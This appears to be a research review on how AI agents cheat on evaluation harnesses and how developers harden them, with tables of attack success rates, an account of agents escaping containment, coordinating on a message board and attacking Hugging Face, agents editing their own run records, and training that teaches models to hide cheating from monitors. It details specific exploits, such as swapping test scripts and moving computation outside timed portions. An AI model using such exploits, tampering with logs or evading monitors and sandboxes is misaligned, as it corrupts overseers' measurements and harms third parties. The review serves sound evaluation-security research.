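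The improvement was also uneven. Once the researchers had loosened the two repairs that blocked honest kernels, the harness after round 2 let through 2% of Gemini's blind attacks, the one after round 5 let through 61%, and those from round 8 onwards let through none. Without the loosening, the round 5 harness stopped all the blind attacks but also rejected every honest kernel. Loosening a repair to accept honest kernels can therefore let attacks through again, so evaluators need to repeat the attacks after every such change.

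Terminal Bench was harder to secure. On 77 tasks, hardening cut the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's blind attacks from 39% to 17%, but cut that of its hinted attacks only from 50% to 39%. The honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%, so the hardened harness rejected about one honest solution for every two additional blind attacks it stopped.

One of these tasks asks the agent to repair a program that fits a statistical model. Attackers had passed it by setting a flag that marks the calculation as successfully finished. The fixer added a test that compares the program's intermediate results with a reference. This blocked the exploit but also rejected honest solutions that used a slightly different, valid form of the model. The loop missed this because its solver hadn't written a solution of that kind.

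The hinted attacks did so well because all eight hints involved tampering with the environment where the scoring code runs, which the agent still shared in June. In the most successful attack, the agent leaves a background program running to replace the test script when it appears. This attack worked in 87% of runs before hardening and 73% afterwards. The fixer could add guards to the shared environment but could not separate the agent from the scoring code.

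### October 2026: isolate first, then repair

Zeng and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the June one, changed the order by putting the scoring code in a separate sandbox before starting the loop. The fixer can also shorten the list of files that pass from the agent to the scorer.

They also made it harder to accept a bad repair. A model reviews each repair and rejects any that weakens a real check or changes what counts as finishing the task. A program then replays earlier honest solutions, all of which must still pass. Finally, a solver that has seen neither the scoring code nor a reference solution must do the task from scratch.

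On an image classification task, a repair passed all 11 replays, but the new solver's program failed because it relied on a file that the fixer had removed from the list. The loop rejected the repair, and the fixer put the file back while keeping its new checks.

The weak model was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the three attackers were stronger. Each attacker made three attempts at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Each cell below gives the percentage of successful runs on the original harness, then after isolation alone, then after the full loop.

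| Attacker | Blind attack | Hinted attack | Source-aware attack | Honest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5 → 19.9 → 7.8 | 88.2 → 3.9 → 2.3 | 82.4 → 89.9 → 49.3 | 90.5 → 91.2 → 92.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 → 30.1 → 12.1 | 95.4 → 18.3 → 5.2 | 99.3 → 96.1 → 63.1 | 93.1 → 94.4 → 91.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 → 19.9 → 8.2 | 23.2 → 3.3 → 1.0 | 83.3 → 78.4 → 40.2 | 80.7 → 81.4 → 79.1 |

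Isolation alone defeated most of the hinted attacks that had survived in June. Hinted attackers then did worse than blind ones, probably because the hints led them to try exploits that no longer worked. Isolation made little difference to source-aware attackers, who could read exactly what the tests checked and write something that passed. Only the loop lowered their success rate, and it kept the honest pass rate within about two points of where it started. In June, hardening had lowered the honest pass rate by 11 points.

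The attackers were told to cheat, so these rates measure how often they succeed when they try. The share of false scores would be lower in ordinary use. If Opus 5 tried to cheat in 10% of its runs, near the middle of the range that AISI measured for other models, and succeeded at the blind rate of 12.1%, about 1.2% of its scores would be false. This assumes that agents are as likely to succeed when they cheat unprompted as when they are told to, which may not be true because they would probably cheat on different tasks.

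### Which parts of the method matter

Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and attacked each resulting harness with Opus 5. They also tried a simpler method, in which the attacker collects up to 15 successful attacks on the isolated harness and the fixer makes one repair against all of them.

| Version of the method | Blind attack | Source-aware attack | Honest pass rate |
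|---|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |
| Attacker in the loop can't read the scoring code | 25.8% | 91.2% | 93.8% |
| Fixer can't change the list of copied files | 24.2% | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| No isolation | 33.3% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Single repair, validated | 24.5% | 83.3% | 93.8% |
| Single repair, not validated | 18.6% | 72.5% | 83.0% |
| No replay of honest solutions | 9.5% | 65.7% | 87.6% |
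| No new solver | 9.8% | 73.2% | 91.5% |
| No review of repairs | 13.7% | 66.3% | 93.5% |
| No validation at all | 7.5% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

Giving the weak attacker access to the scoring code made the finished harness harder to attack, as intended. Without that access, the harness let through about twice as many blind attacks, and source-aware attackers succeeded almost as often as they had after isolation alone. The June ablations support this. When the attacker in the loop worked blind, the hardened Terminal Bench was no better against hinted attacks than the original, and by one measure it was worse. Zhong and colleagues think the repairs added new scripts that the hinted attacks could exploit.

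Validation matters because it keeps the harness from rejecting honest solutions. The harness with no validation had the lowest attack success rates in the table, but it also rejected about a fifth of the honest solutions that the full version accepted. Removing only the replays lowered acceptance by under four points, and removing either of the other two steps alone didn't lower it at all, so the steps probably catch many of the same mistakes.

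The loop beat the single repair, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be partly because it used about six times as much model time. They also describe a task, fixing a bug in an astronomy library, where the order of events mattered. The single repair added tests that relied on a comparison function the submitted code could replace. In the loop, the attacker replaced that function, and the fixer then wrote its own comparison. Opus 5 with access to the code broke the single repair's version in all three attempts and the loop's version in none.

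### Diminishing returns

The gains came early. Zeng and colleagues also attacked the harness as it stood after different numbers of rounds, again with Opus 5.

| Rounds of the loop | Blind attack | Source-aware attack | Honest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (isolation only) | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

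The blind rate barely changed after round 5. The source-aware rate fell by almost 10 points per round at first and by less than one point per round at the end. From round 10 to round 15 it fell by about 6% of its value, and at that pace it would take nearly 60 more rounds to halve. This crude projection suggests that the same weak model would need much more time to make the harness safe against an attacker who can read the code.

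More rounds may not help, because the loop normally stops working on a task after the weak attacker fails three times in a row, even if a stronger attacker would still find holes.

In one KernelBench task, for example, the agent has to write a fast kernel that averages a very large table of numbers. The weak attacker, GPT-5.6 Terra, found five exploits one after another.

- It overwrote the stored answers with zeros and returned zeros. The fixer then let only the kernel's own file through to the scorer.
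- It read the stored answers. The fixer made the harness run the kernel before those answers existed.
- It altered the reference program while its kernel was running. The fixer took away the kernel's permission to do so.
- It returned correct results during the correctness check and zeros during the timed runs. The fixer added a check on every timed run.
- It calculated the right result once and returned the stored copy each time. The fixer gave every run a new input, which takes up about 8 gigabytes.

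Each repair passed all the validation steps. The next three attacks failed, and the loop marked the task as robust. Opus 5 then found a sixth exploit. It did the calculation on the CPU and sent only tiny jobs to the GPU. The harness timed only the GPU, so the kernel seemed extremely fast. The fixer had not closed this hole because Terra, the weak model, had never found it, even though the general idea of doing work outside the timed portion was public.

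### Where hardening works best

The same method gave very different results on other benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues applied it to 53 KernelBench tasks, where a separate program timed the GPU from outside, and to 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of command-line tasks that other researchers generated automatically. The table shows success rates before hardening and after the full loop.

| Benchmark and attacker | Blind attack | Source-aware attack | Honest pass rate |
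|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0% | 95.6% → 62.9% | 95.6% → 96.9% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% | 98.7% → 98.1% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.9% | 64.2% → 44.0% | 92.5% → 90.6% |
| SETA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.0% → 20.2% | 80.6% → 66.2% | 94.2% → 90.3% |
| SETA, Claude Opus 5 | 90.1% → 35.1% | 98.9% → 74.2% | 95.3% → 90.3% |
| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2% → 27.5% | 92.9% → 71.8% | 92.5% → 84.5% |

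Against blind attackers, the KernelBench harness comes close to meeting the standard for keeping pace, at least for these models. Almost all of the improvement came from isolation and outside timing, which had cut blind attackers' success rate to between 0% and 3.1% before the loop began. KernelBench also defines a correct answer exactly, so few easy exploits remain once an agent can't touch the clock or the reference.

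SETA tasks have no such definition. Their tests often check for signs of the work, such as a report with the right headings, which an agent can produce without doing the work. Isolation doesn't prevent this. After hardening, Opus 5 still broke half of the SETA tasks in three blind tries. About 78 of the roughly 96 tasks it could still break blind across the three benchmarks were from SETA. Honest pass rates also fell most on SETA, by eight points for Gemini.

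Attack success rates are much higher in the source-aware columns. On KernelBench, where blind attacks almost never worked, attackers with the source code succeeded in 44% to 81% of runs and broke three quarters to nine tenths of the tasks at least once.

This matters less if only an unusual attacker would have source access, because evaluators can then keep the code private and rely on the blind figures. That is harder once a hardened harness is public, as Zeng and colleagues plan to make theirs, because an agent may find the code online or may have read it in training.

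But the loop rests on the idea that a weak model with the code can imitate a stronger model without it. If so, the same should hold to some extent for the test attackers, and Opus 5's results with the code would be a rough preview of a later model's results without it. Those results are bad for the harness. However, some attacks by models with the code depend on details that nobody could guess. In June the researchers told their attacker to leave out such exploits, but the October test attackers could use anything they read. The true figure for a later model without the code probably lies between the two columns, and the studies can't show where.

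### What hardening costs

The hardening loop is cheap. Zeng and colleagues estimate that it cost $1.45 per task in model time on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench, leaving out some calls to the models that judged attacks and reviewed repairs. By comparison, Thaman puts a single test run of a leading model on his own tasks at $5 to $50. In June, Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on models for all their hardening, ablations and test attacks, and the main KernelBench experiments used eight high-end GPUs for about two days.

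This price doesn't include preparing a reference solution for each task or, for the October method, the stock of checked honest solutions it needs to replay. Hardening also adds overhead for as long as the harness is in use, such as the extra 25% to 31% of running time in Atinafu and Cohen's tests, or the new 8-gigabyte input for every timed run of the averaging kernel.

At these prices, money doesn't limit hardening. A developer could afford ten times as many rounds or a stronger attacker, but can't buy an attacker as strong as the next model.

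### Stronger models, but not later ones

The test attackers were stronger than the models that did the hardening, but they were not from a later generation. Luna, Terra and Sol all belong to the GPT-5.6 family, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro are close relatives. Claude is a better test because it comes from another developer, but it is from the same period. Zhong and colleagues argue that such models tend to come up with the same exploits, so this resemblance may explain some of the success of weak-to-strong hardening.

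In the October figures for Terminal Bench and KernelBench, the better a model was at the honest tasks before hardening, the more often it broke the hardened harness when given the code. Opus 5 came first on both counts, Sol second and Gemini third. On SETA, Gemini did better than Sol, which breaks the pattern. Three models are too few to fit a trend, but nothing in the figures suggests that a fixed harness gets harder to break as attackers improve.

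The measurements also rely on a model's judgement. In October, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each successful attack was a real exploit or an honest solution, including its own attacks. If it mistook subtle exploits for honest work, the reported attack success rate was too low. The honest pass rates had no such check, so an agent that cheated unprompted would count as an honest success. In June, the headline figures counted every attack that passed, and a judge later classed 10% of those passes as honest. With those passes excluded, the blind rate on Terminal Bench fell from 31.5% to 12.7% instead of from 39% to 17%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

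Each attacker in the October test had three tries per task and got no feedback between tries, which is much milder than training. Zeng and colleagues suggest running their loop during training so that repairs keep up with the model, but they have not yet tried this.

The most important restriction is that a weak model can harden a task only if it can also solve it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a repair still lets honest work through. Zhong and colleagues started with 100 Terminal Bench tasks and dropped 23 that their solver couldn't pass. The 102 tasks in the October comparisons were all tasks that Luna could both solve and cheat on. This leaves out the difficult tasks, which evaluators most need for measuring a stronger model and on which a strong agent has the most reason to cheat. Reference solutions written by people could partly replace the solver, but the June KernelBench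 run used them, and its repairs blocked the standard way of writing a kernel.

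## Where does cheating move when the harness is closed to it?

An agent that can't tamper with the scoring code still has a computer and often a network connection. Rogero claims that when developers close one way of cheating, agents "often escalate" to another. If he is right, a low attack success rate may only mean that the cheating has moved outside the harness.

In his account, agents that can't find leaked answers on the web or in papers go to the benchmark's source code. If developers restrict access to that, the agents look for workarounds and then for copies on other companies' sites, and in at least one case they attacked such a company. But no single agent took all these steps. They come from models by three developers on different tests, so they don't show that closing one route made an agent take the next. Showing that would require closing a route and observing what the agent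 does afterward.

### Two attempts to close the same leak

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model by reinforcement learning on real bugs from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. As on SWE-bench Pro, a project's saved history could contain the fix, so the team applied the standard repair, removing the project's link to GitHub and the labels that point to other versions of the code. Later in training, the agents found new ways to get the history, such as restoring the link or downloading the project again. The team attributes this to the model's growing ability.

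The team kept network access because agents need it to install software and read documentation, but added a rule that blocks any command containing both a link to a code repository and the name of a common download tool, and returns an explanation to the agent. After reading transcripts, the team concluded that the blocker had "effectively eliminated" the cheating. The average run grew from 50 turns to 130 during training with the blocker, which the team interprets as the model learning to work on longer problems.

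The team plots scores on SWE-bench Verified during training with and without the blocker, and Rogero reprints the curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. The scores without the blocker count both fixes the model worked out itself and fixes it retrieved. The finished model scored between 70.6% and 71.3% on the same benchmark, depending on the agent software. The team mentions the standard repair for those runs but not the blocker, so the scores may still include some retrieved fixes.

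The blocker may also have worked only on the routes the team knew about. *The Verification Horizon* shows that three months later, a Qwen model was still looking up outside fixes on tasks the team had already hardened. In one example, the agent searched GitHub for the exact wording of the bug report, as an ordinary programmer might.

The Chinese company Xiaomi found the same leak but reported no such trouble after a similar repair. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how researchers repeatedly confirmed that the model didn't cheat after the repair. However, they had measured the earlier cheating by counting keywords from known commands, a method that would miss a new route. The difference may also come from the models or the length of training, and two cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

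### Finding the answer key

BrowseComp is a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and then looked for its answer key. Hardening the scoring code would not stop this, because the agent never touches that code. Anthropic couldn't block the internet either, since the task is to search it. An evaluator could block the pages that carry the key, but would have to find every copy.

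By Rogero's count, only two of the eighteen attempts succeeded, which barely changes a benchmark score. A more capable model might succeed in most of them. This case isn't evidence that closing one route to cheating sends agents to another, because nobody had closed an easier route. The model may have looked for the key because the questions were hard.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a program with a known security flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability. It intended to keep the agents offline and unable to contact one another.

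Some agents reached the internet anyway and communicated through an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI connected it to its agents.

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

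The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked and were less interested in stealing answers. They had AI analysts classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scoring program was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives overlap, and METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts.

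OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the correct flag, which they had obtained by cheating. They had also read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they expected to fail that check. OpenAI's version of the harness didn't include it, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks without the attack.

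The agents had a working exploit but gave it up because they believed the harness would catch it, though it had no such check. They then moved on to far more harmful exploits. A real check would presumably have had the same effect on these agents. Publishing a harness's design therefore has a drawback even when the scoring code stays private.

Developers other than OpenAI also had such incidents in 2026. Rogero cites Anthropic's account of three real-world incidents during its own cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

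### Displacement or habit?

The agents might have looked outside the harness whether or not anyone had closed the easier routes. Displacement has a simple measure. Suppose a share a of runs cheats by one route and a share b by other routes. Developers close the first route, and the share cheating by other routes rises to b′. The displaced share is then

d = (b′ − b) / a

If the cheating rate through a route is 10% before it is closed (a), and the rate through other routes rises from 2% (b) to 5% (b′) afterwards, then 30% of the blocked cheating has moved elsewhere (d), and total cheating falls from 12% to 5%. If d is 100%, closing the route does not reduce total cheating. None of these cases includes the figures needed to calculate d.

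Thaman's experiment with four defences provides indirect evidence that d is well below 1, at least for models up to late 2025. Each defence alone cut the exploit rate by between a fifth and two fifths. If the agents had switched to one of the remaining exploits every time, closing one would hardly have changed the total. Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro also fell when Jain blocked access to the known fixes, so the model evidently had no equally good substitute for them. Neither result rules out a partial switch to new exploits.

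OpenAI's systems are the clearest example of the opposite. Its agents had been using an earlier message board and unauthorised internet access for weeks. OpenAI blocked the routes it had identified and wiped the message board on 5 and 6 July, then resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found other ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

But agents had been exploring their surroundings before the repair. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave agents training tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. One agent tried to get around the network restrictions, and another left a note asking whether anyone had the missing file. OpenAI later found that agents increasingly probed its infrastructure during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. Some of this probing was rewarded. For example, one agent had to give a post a particular time stamp, but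 the interface had no way to set one, so the agent took control of its machine and changed the time. Agents that had learned to do this in training would probably have explored their surroundings in July even without the repair.

The cases also differ in whether the agent could do the task honestly.

| Case | What the developer had closed | Honest solution possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next training | The project's later history | Yes, people had fixed the bugs before |
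| Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp | Nothing relevant | Yes, by searching the web |
| OpenAI's training tasks in May | Internet access | No, the files were out of reach |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Internet access and contact between agents | Mostly not |
| AISI's faulty task | Systems outside the task, by rule | No |

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to find the board, and agents work longer on tasks they can't solve.

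The benchmark's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved through the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models never solved. Either the estimate is too high, or some of the recorded successes came from another route, which OpenAI's harness would not have detected.

Impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The Qwen agents cheated on bugs that people had fixed, and Opus 4.8 looked up fixes it could apparently have found itself. AISI's models also cheated in many different ways, though their tasks weren't faulty. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, the models looked up answers online, got around network restrictions, probed the evaluation software and attacked unrelated systems.

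Instructions also matter. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often agents compromise its infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when agents ran with the system prompt and agent software that OpenAI gives customers. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary, but they suggest that a blocked agent won't necessarily break out, even on tasks it can't solve.

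### A larger area to defend

Anderson's small, fully checked core is realistic for a scoring program but not for everything else an agent might attack. Once agents look for answers and information outside the scoring program, the designer also has to secure the sandbox, the shared services that agents use, the developer's network and the records of each run. Other companies' systems are also at risk, which the designer can't repair.

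Large test runs make containment harder. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. If each agent had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 agents working separately would find one. In earlier calculations of this kind, agents didn't share their discoveries, but a message board makes one agent's discovery available to every agent that reads it. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

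Evaluators have an advantage over a single agent because it never learns whether its attack worked. Cooperation also weakens this advantage. Some agents on the board gave up their own chance of passing to collect information about the scoring program for the others. METR found no general way around the scorer among the results, but the agents did learn part of how it ran.

The agents' records are a particular concern, because evaluators use them to catch whatever the harness misses. At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed interest in altering their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had changed parts of the record to show a different action or result from the real one. The changes METR found were all small, obvious tests, but it points out that skilful ones would be harder to notice. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders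 and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless OpenAI means different logs from the transcripts it gave METR.

OpenAI's repairs after the attack are mostly ordinary network security. It is limiting connections from its research systems to a short list of approved destinations, and it blocks high-risk test runs from reaching the internet, including through other services. Untrusted code must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly. The company assumes any single part may fail and tries to keep the failure from spreading.

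The other large change is that OpenAI now also uses AI systems to monitor agents' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation runs. It wants these monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show that an alert is false within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the run. OpenAI says the current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is weak evidence that it would catch the next attack, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

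Alerts also have to lead to action. Axios reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. On 27 June, for instance, a security tool detected suspicious network scanning, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

Stricter isolation would prevent many of these attacks, but research agents need software packages, documentation and sometimes live data. The more of these a developer cuts off, the fewer realistic tasks its agents can do, and some tasks become impossible by accident, as happened in May.

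Letting agents hand a task back would take less work than securing a whole network, and it sharply reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3 on ImpossibleBench. Removing impossible tasks would also take less work, but METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited, and OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. Dropping every unsolved task would remove the hard ones that evaluators need.

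## Can training agents not to cheat make up for the holes that remain?

A hole in a harness does no harm if agents don't use it, so developers who can't close every hole can try to train agents not to exploit the ones that remain. If they succeed, the training also protects against holes that nobody has found yet.

### Three rates multiplied together

How much this helps depends on the share of runs that end in a false score nobody notices:

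undetected false scores = attempt rate × success rate × share undetected

The last factor is the share of successful cheats that get past every monitor and reviewer. Training mainly affects the attempt rate, while hardening mainly affects the success rate.

Opus 5's blind attacks on the hardened Terminal Bench tasks succeeded 12.1% of the time. At that rate, if nobody looks for cheating, an agent that tries to cheat in 10% of runs gets a false score in 1.2% of all runs. An agent that tries in 80% of runs, as Opus 4.6 did on an early version of MirrorCode, gets a false score in 9.7%.

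Rearranging the formula gives the highest attempt rate an evaluator can tolerate. The table lists this rate for a limit of 1% false scores, using Opus 5's success rates after hardening. The monitor in the last column catches 44% of cheats, the share GPT-5.4 caught when Bercovich and colleagues showed it only the agents' actions and results.

| Harness and attack | Success rate | Tolerable attempt rate, no monitor | Tolerable attempt rate, with monitor |
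|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, blind | 12.1% | 8.3% | 14.8% |
| SETA, blind | 35.1% | 2.8% | 5.1% |
| Terminal Bench, source-aware | 63.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |

The lowest attempt rate in AISI's comparison, 7.8%, would be acceptable in the first row but too high in the other two, with or without the monitor.

These calculations are only illustrative. The formula is exact if all three rates come from the same runs, but here the attempt rates come from one set of models and tasks, the success rates from a model that was told to cheat and was tested on different tasks, and the detection rate from a third study. The share of false scores also depends on which tasks the agent cheats on. Opus 5's successes all came from 18 of the 102 hardened tasks, where about two-thirds of its attacks worked. If an agent cheats in 10% of runs, the average success rate gives 1.2% false scores, but the share would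 be nearly 7% if all the attempts were on those 18 tasks and zero if they were all on the other 84.

### Penalising the cheating that a monitor catches

The most direct way to lower the attempt rate is to monitor the model during training and take reward away when it cheats. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small language model. In the main set-up, the model solves programming problems but can also redefine the function that runs the tests, so that any answer passes. The monitors were a larger language model that judged each answer and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

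With a simple penalty from either monitor, the model still learned to cheat in most of the ten training runs. The reason is partly arithmetic. A program that passes the tests earns 3 points and one that compiles earns half a point, so an unpunished cheat earns 3.5. Suppose that the penalty is also 3 points and that the monitor is right 90% of the time. Cheating then earns, on average,

3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

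Honest attempts solve about 35% of the problems, and the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of them, so honest work earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Honest work earns more reward here. More generally, if the model can solve a share q of the problems honestly, honest work and cheating earn equal reward when the monitor's accuracy is 1 − q/2. That is about 83% for a model that solves 35% of the problems and 95% for one that solves 10%. On problems the model can't solve at all, only a perfect monitor would remove the incentive to cheat.

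This calculation assumes the monitor's mistakes are random, but real monitors make mistakes that a model can learn to cause. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors with random errors and found that they worked at least as well as real ones that were equally or more accurate. Against the real judge, the model increasingly added explanations that made its cheating look harmless. Such explanations followed the code in 5% of cheating answers without a monitor and 29% with one.

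Penalties may therefore teach a model to conceal its cheating, which would lower the attempt rate that evaluators see and raise the share of cheats that go undetected. If the true attempt rate falls from 40% to 10% while the undetected share of successful cheats rises from 20% to 80%, the number of undetected false scores stays the same. Using a different judge doesn't necessarily solve this. In three of the runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges the model had never trained against. The Qwen team's model may likewise have learned to evade the monitor it trained with.

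Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training, although all the judges had looked about equally good beforehand. Easier problems also helped, as expected from the arithmetic. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. It could initially solve 20% of the hard problems and 49% of the easier ones.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks. In one, the model answered medical questions and could earn partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. A better judge, a lower threshold for flagging answers and easier questions reduced this flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of correct answers. In the other, the model wrote biographies and could gain by inventing facts. An improved judge stopped the inventions, but an improved probe barely reduced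 them.

These small experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about. Wong and colleagues say that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of the training tasks.

### Permitting cheating in training

A second method assumes that some cheating will happen in training and is meant to limit what the model learns from it. The concern is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of misbehaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. In the best-known example, a model trained on insecure code went on to give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis.

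In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that permits or even requests the unwanted behaviour, then remove it afterwards. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission is following instructions, so rewarding the cheating has less effect on how it behaves elsewhere.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested the method on a small Qwen model trained entirely on examples of cheating at programming problems. The model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly if it had trained with the instruction. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

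*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a stronger version of the effect. During training, two small Qwen models received a note explaining how to make the test program accept any answer, and they used the trick nearly every time. When the researchers removed the note, the cheating almost disappeared.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method on production models. In Anthropic's own study, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that the method substantially reduced emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning.

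Dubiński and colleagues found that the misbehaviour can return when a prompt contains a trigger. They trained GPT-4.1 on questions whose harmless-looking answers matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model later gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question was formatted like the training examples. When training included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies of the model gave that name rarely or never. But when the researchers used the instruction again in testing, the rate rose to almost 100%. Similar instructions also brought the persona back in some copies, as did one with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

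That experiment trained the model on text it hadn't written, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, so Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers it had written itself. Under the original training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the training answers. They found no misaligned answers under similar or opposite instructions. Results with other models were mixed, so training on a model's own answers seems to reduce the problem without reliably removing it.

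None of these experiments measured cheating on a scoring harness, but they raise the possibility that telling an agent not to exploit the tests could revive the cheating that training suppressed, because the instruction has much the same form as an inoculation prompt, despite its opposite meaning. Evaluators could at least look for such triggers systematically. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the instructions that best revive a suppressed behaviour put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity between these internal states predicted a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording did.

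Inoculation also doesn't make the training more useful, because a model that has permission to cheat and does so nearly every time gets little practice at the task.

### What a leaky harness teaches

Both methods treat the effects of a harness that rewards cheating. A developer can also fix the holes in the training harness, since training with them teaches the model to look for holes.

When Wong and colleagues left a loophole open on hard programming problems, the model learned to exploit it in all ten runs, without being prompted to cheat or shown examples of it.

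The lesson may also carry over to other harnesses. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at Anthropic in which Qi and colleagues trained agents on deliberately vulnerable tasks. In later simulated tests, the agents attacked third parties' systems to earn higher rewards.

How much a model still learns to cheat under a hardened harness depends on how hard the tasks are. With a pass/fail reward and no monitor, cheating earns more reward than honest work when it succeeds more often. On the hardened Terminal Bench tasks, Opus 5 passed 91.2% of the time when working honestly and 12.1% when cheating blind, so training on tasks like these would mostly favour honesty. On a task that the model solves honestly only 5% of the time, the same 12.1% success rate would favour cheating. Developers want to train on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, where a small remaining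 hole matters most.

Hardening the training harness therefore lowers two of the three factors. Fewer attempts succeed, and a model that has seldom gained from cheating probably tries it less often, even on unhardened harnesses. A benchmark's designers can lower only the success rate, because someone else has already trained the agent.

Developers could also reward honesty directly, but that reward needs a harness too. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run after agents learned to earn such a reward by filling their answers with disclaimers.

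### How often current agents cheat

CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety published in September 2026, measures attempts to cheat in ten categories of work. In most tasks, the instructions make clear that the agent should do its own work, a planted clue points to a way to avoid doing so, and a specific action counts as cheating.

In one task, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken. The image's metadata points to another file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. In the mathematical tasks, the agent works on an unsolved problem, and the workspace leads to an archive that supposedly contains a finished proof.

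| Agent | All ten categories | Mathematical research | All categories, with "Don't cheat!" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 62% | n/a |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 82% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 92% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 90% | 3% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 75% | n/a |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 95% | n/a |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 52% | n/a |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 98% | 59% |
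| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 98% | n/a |

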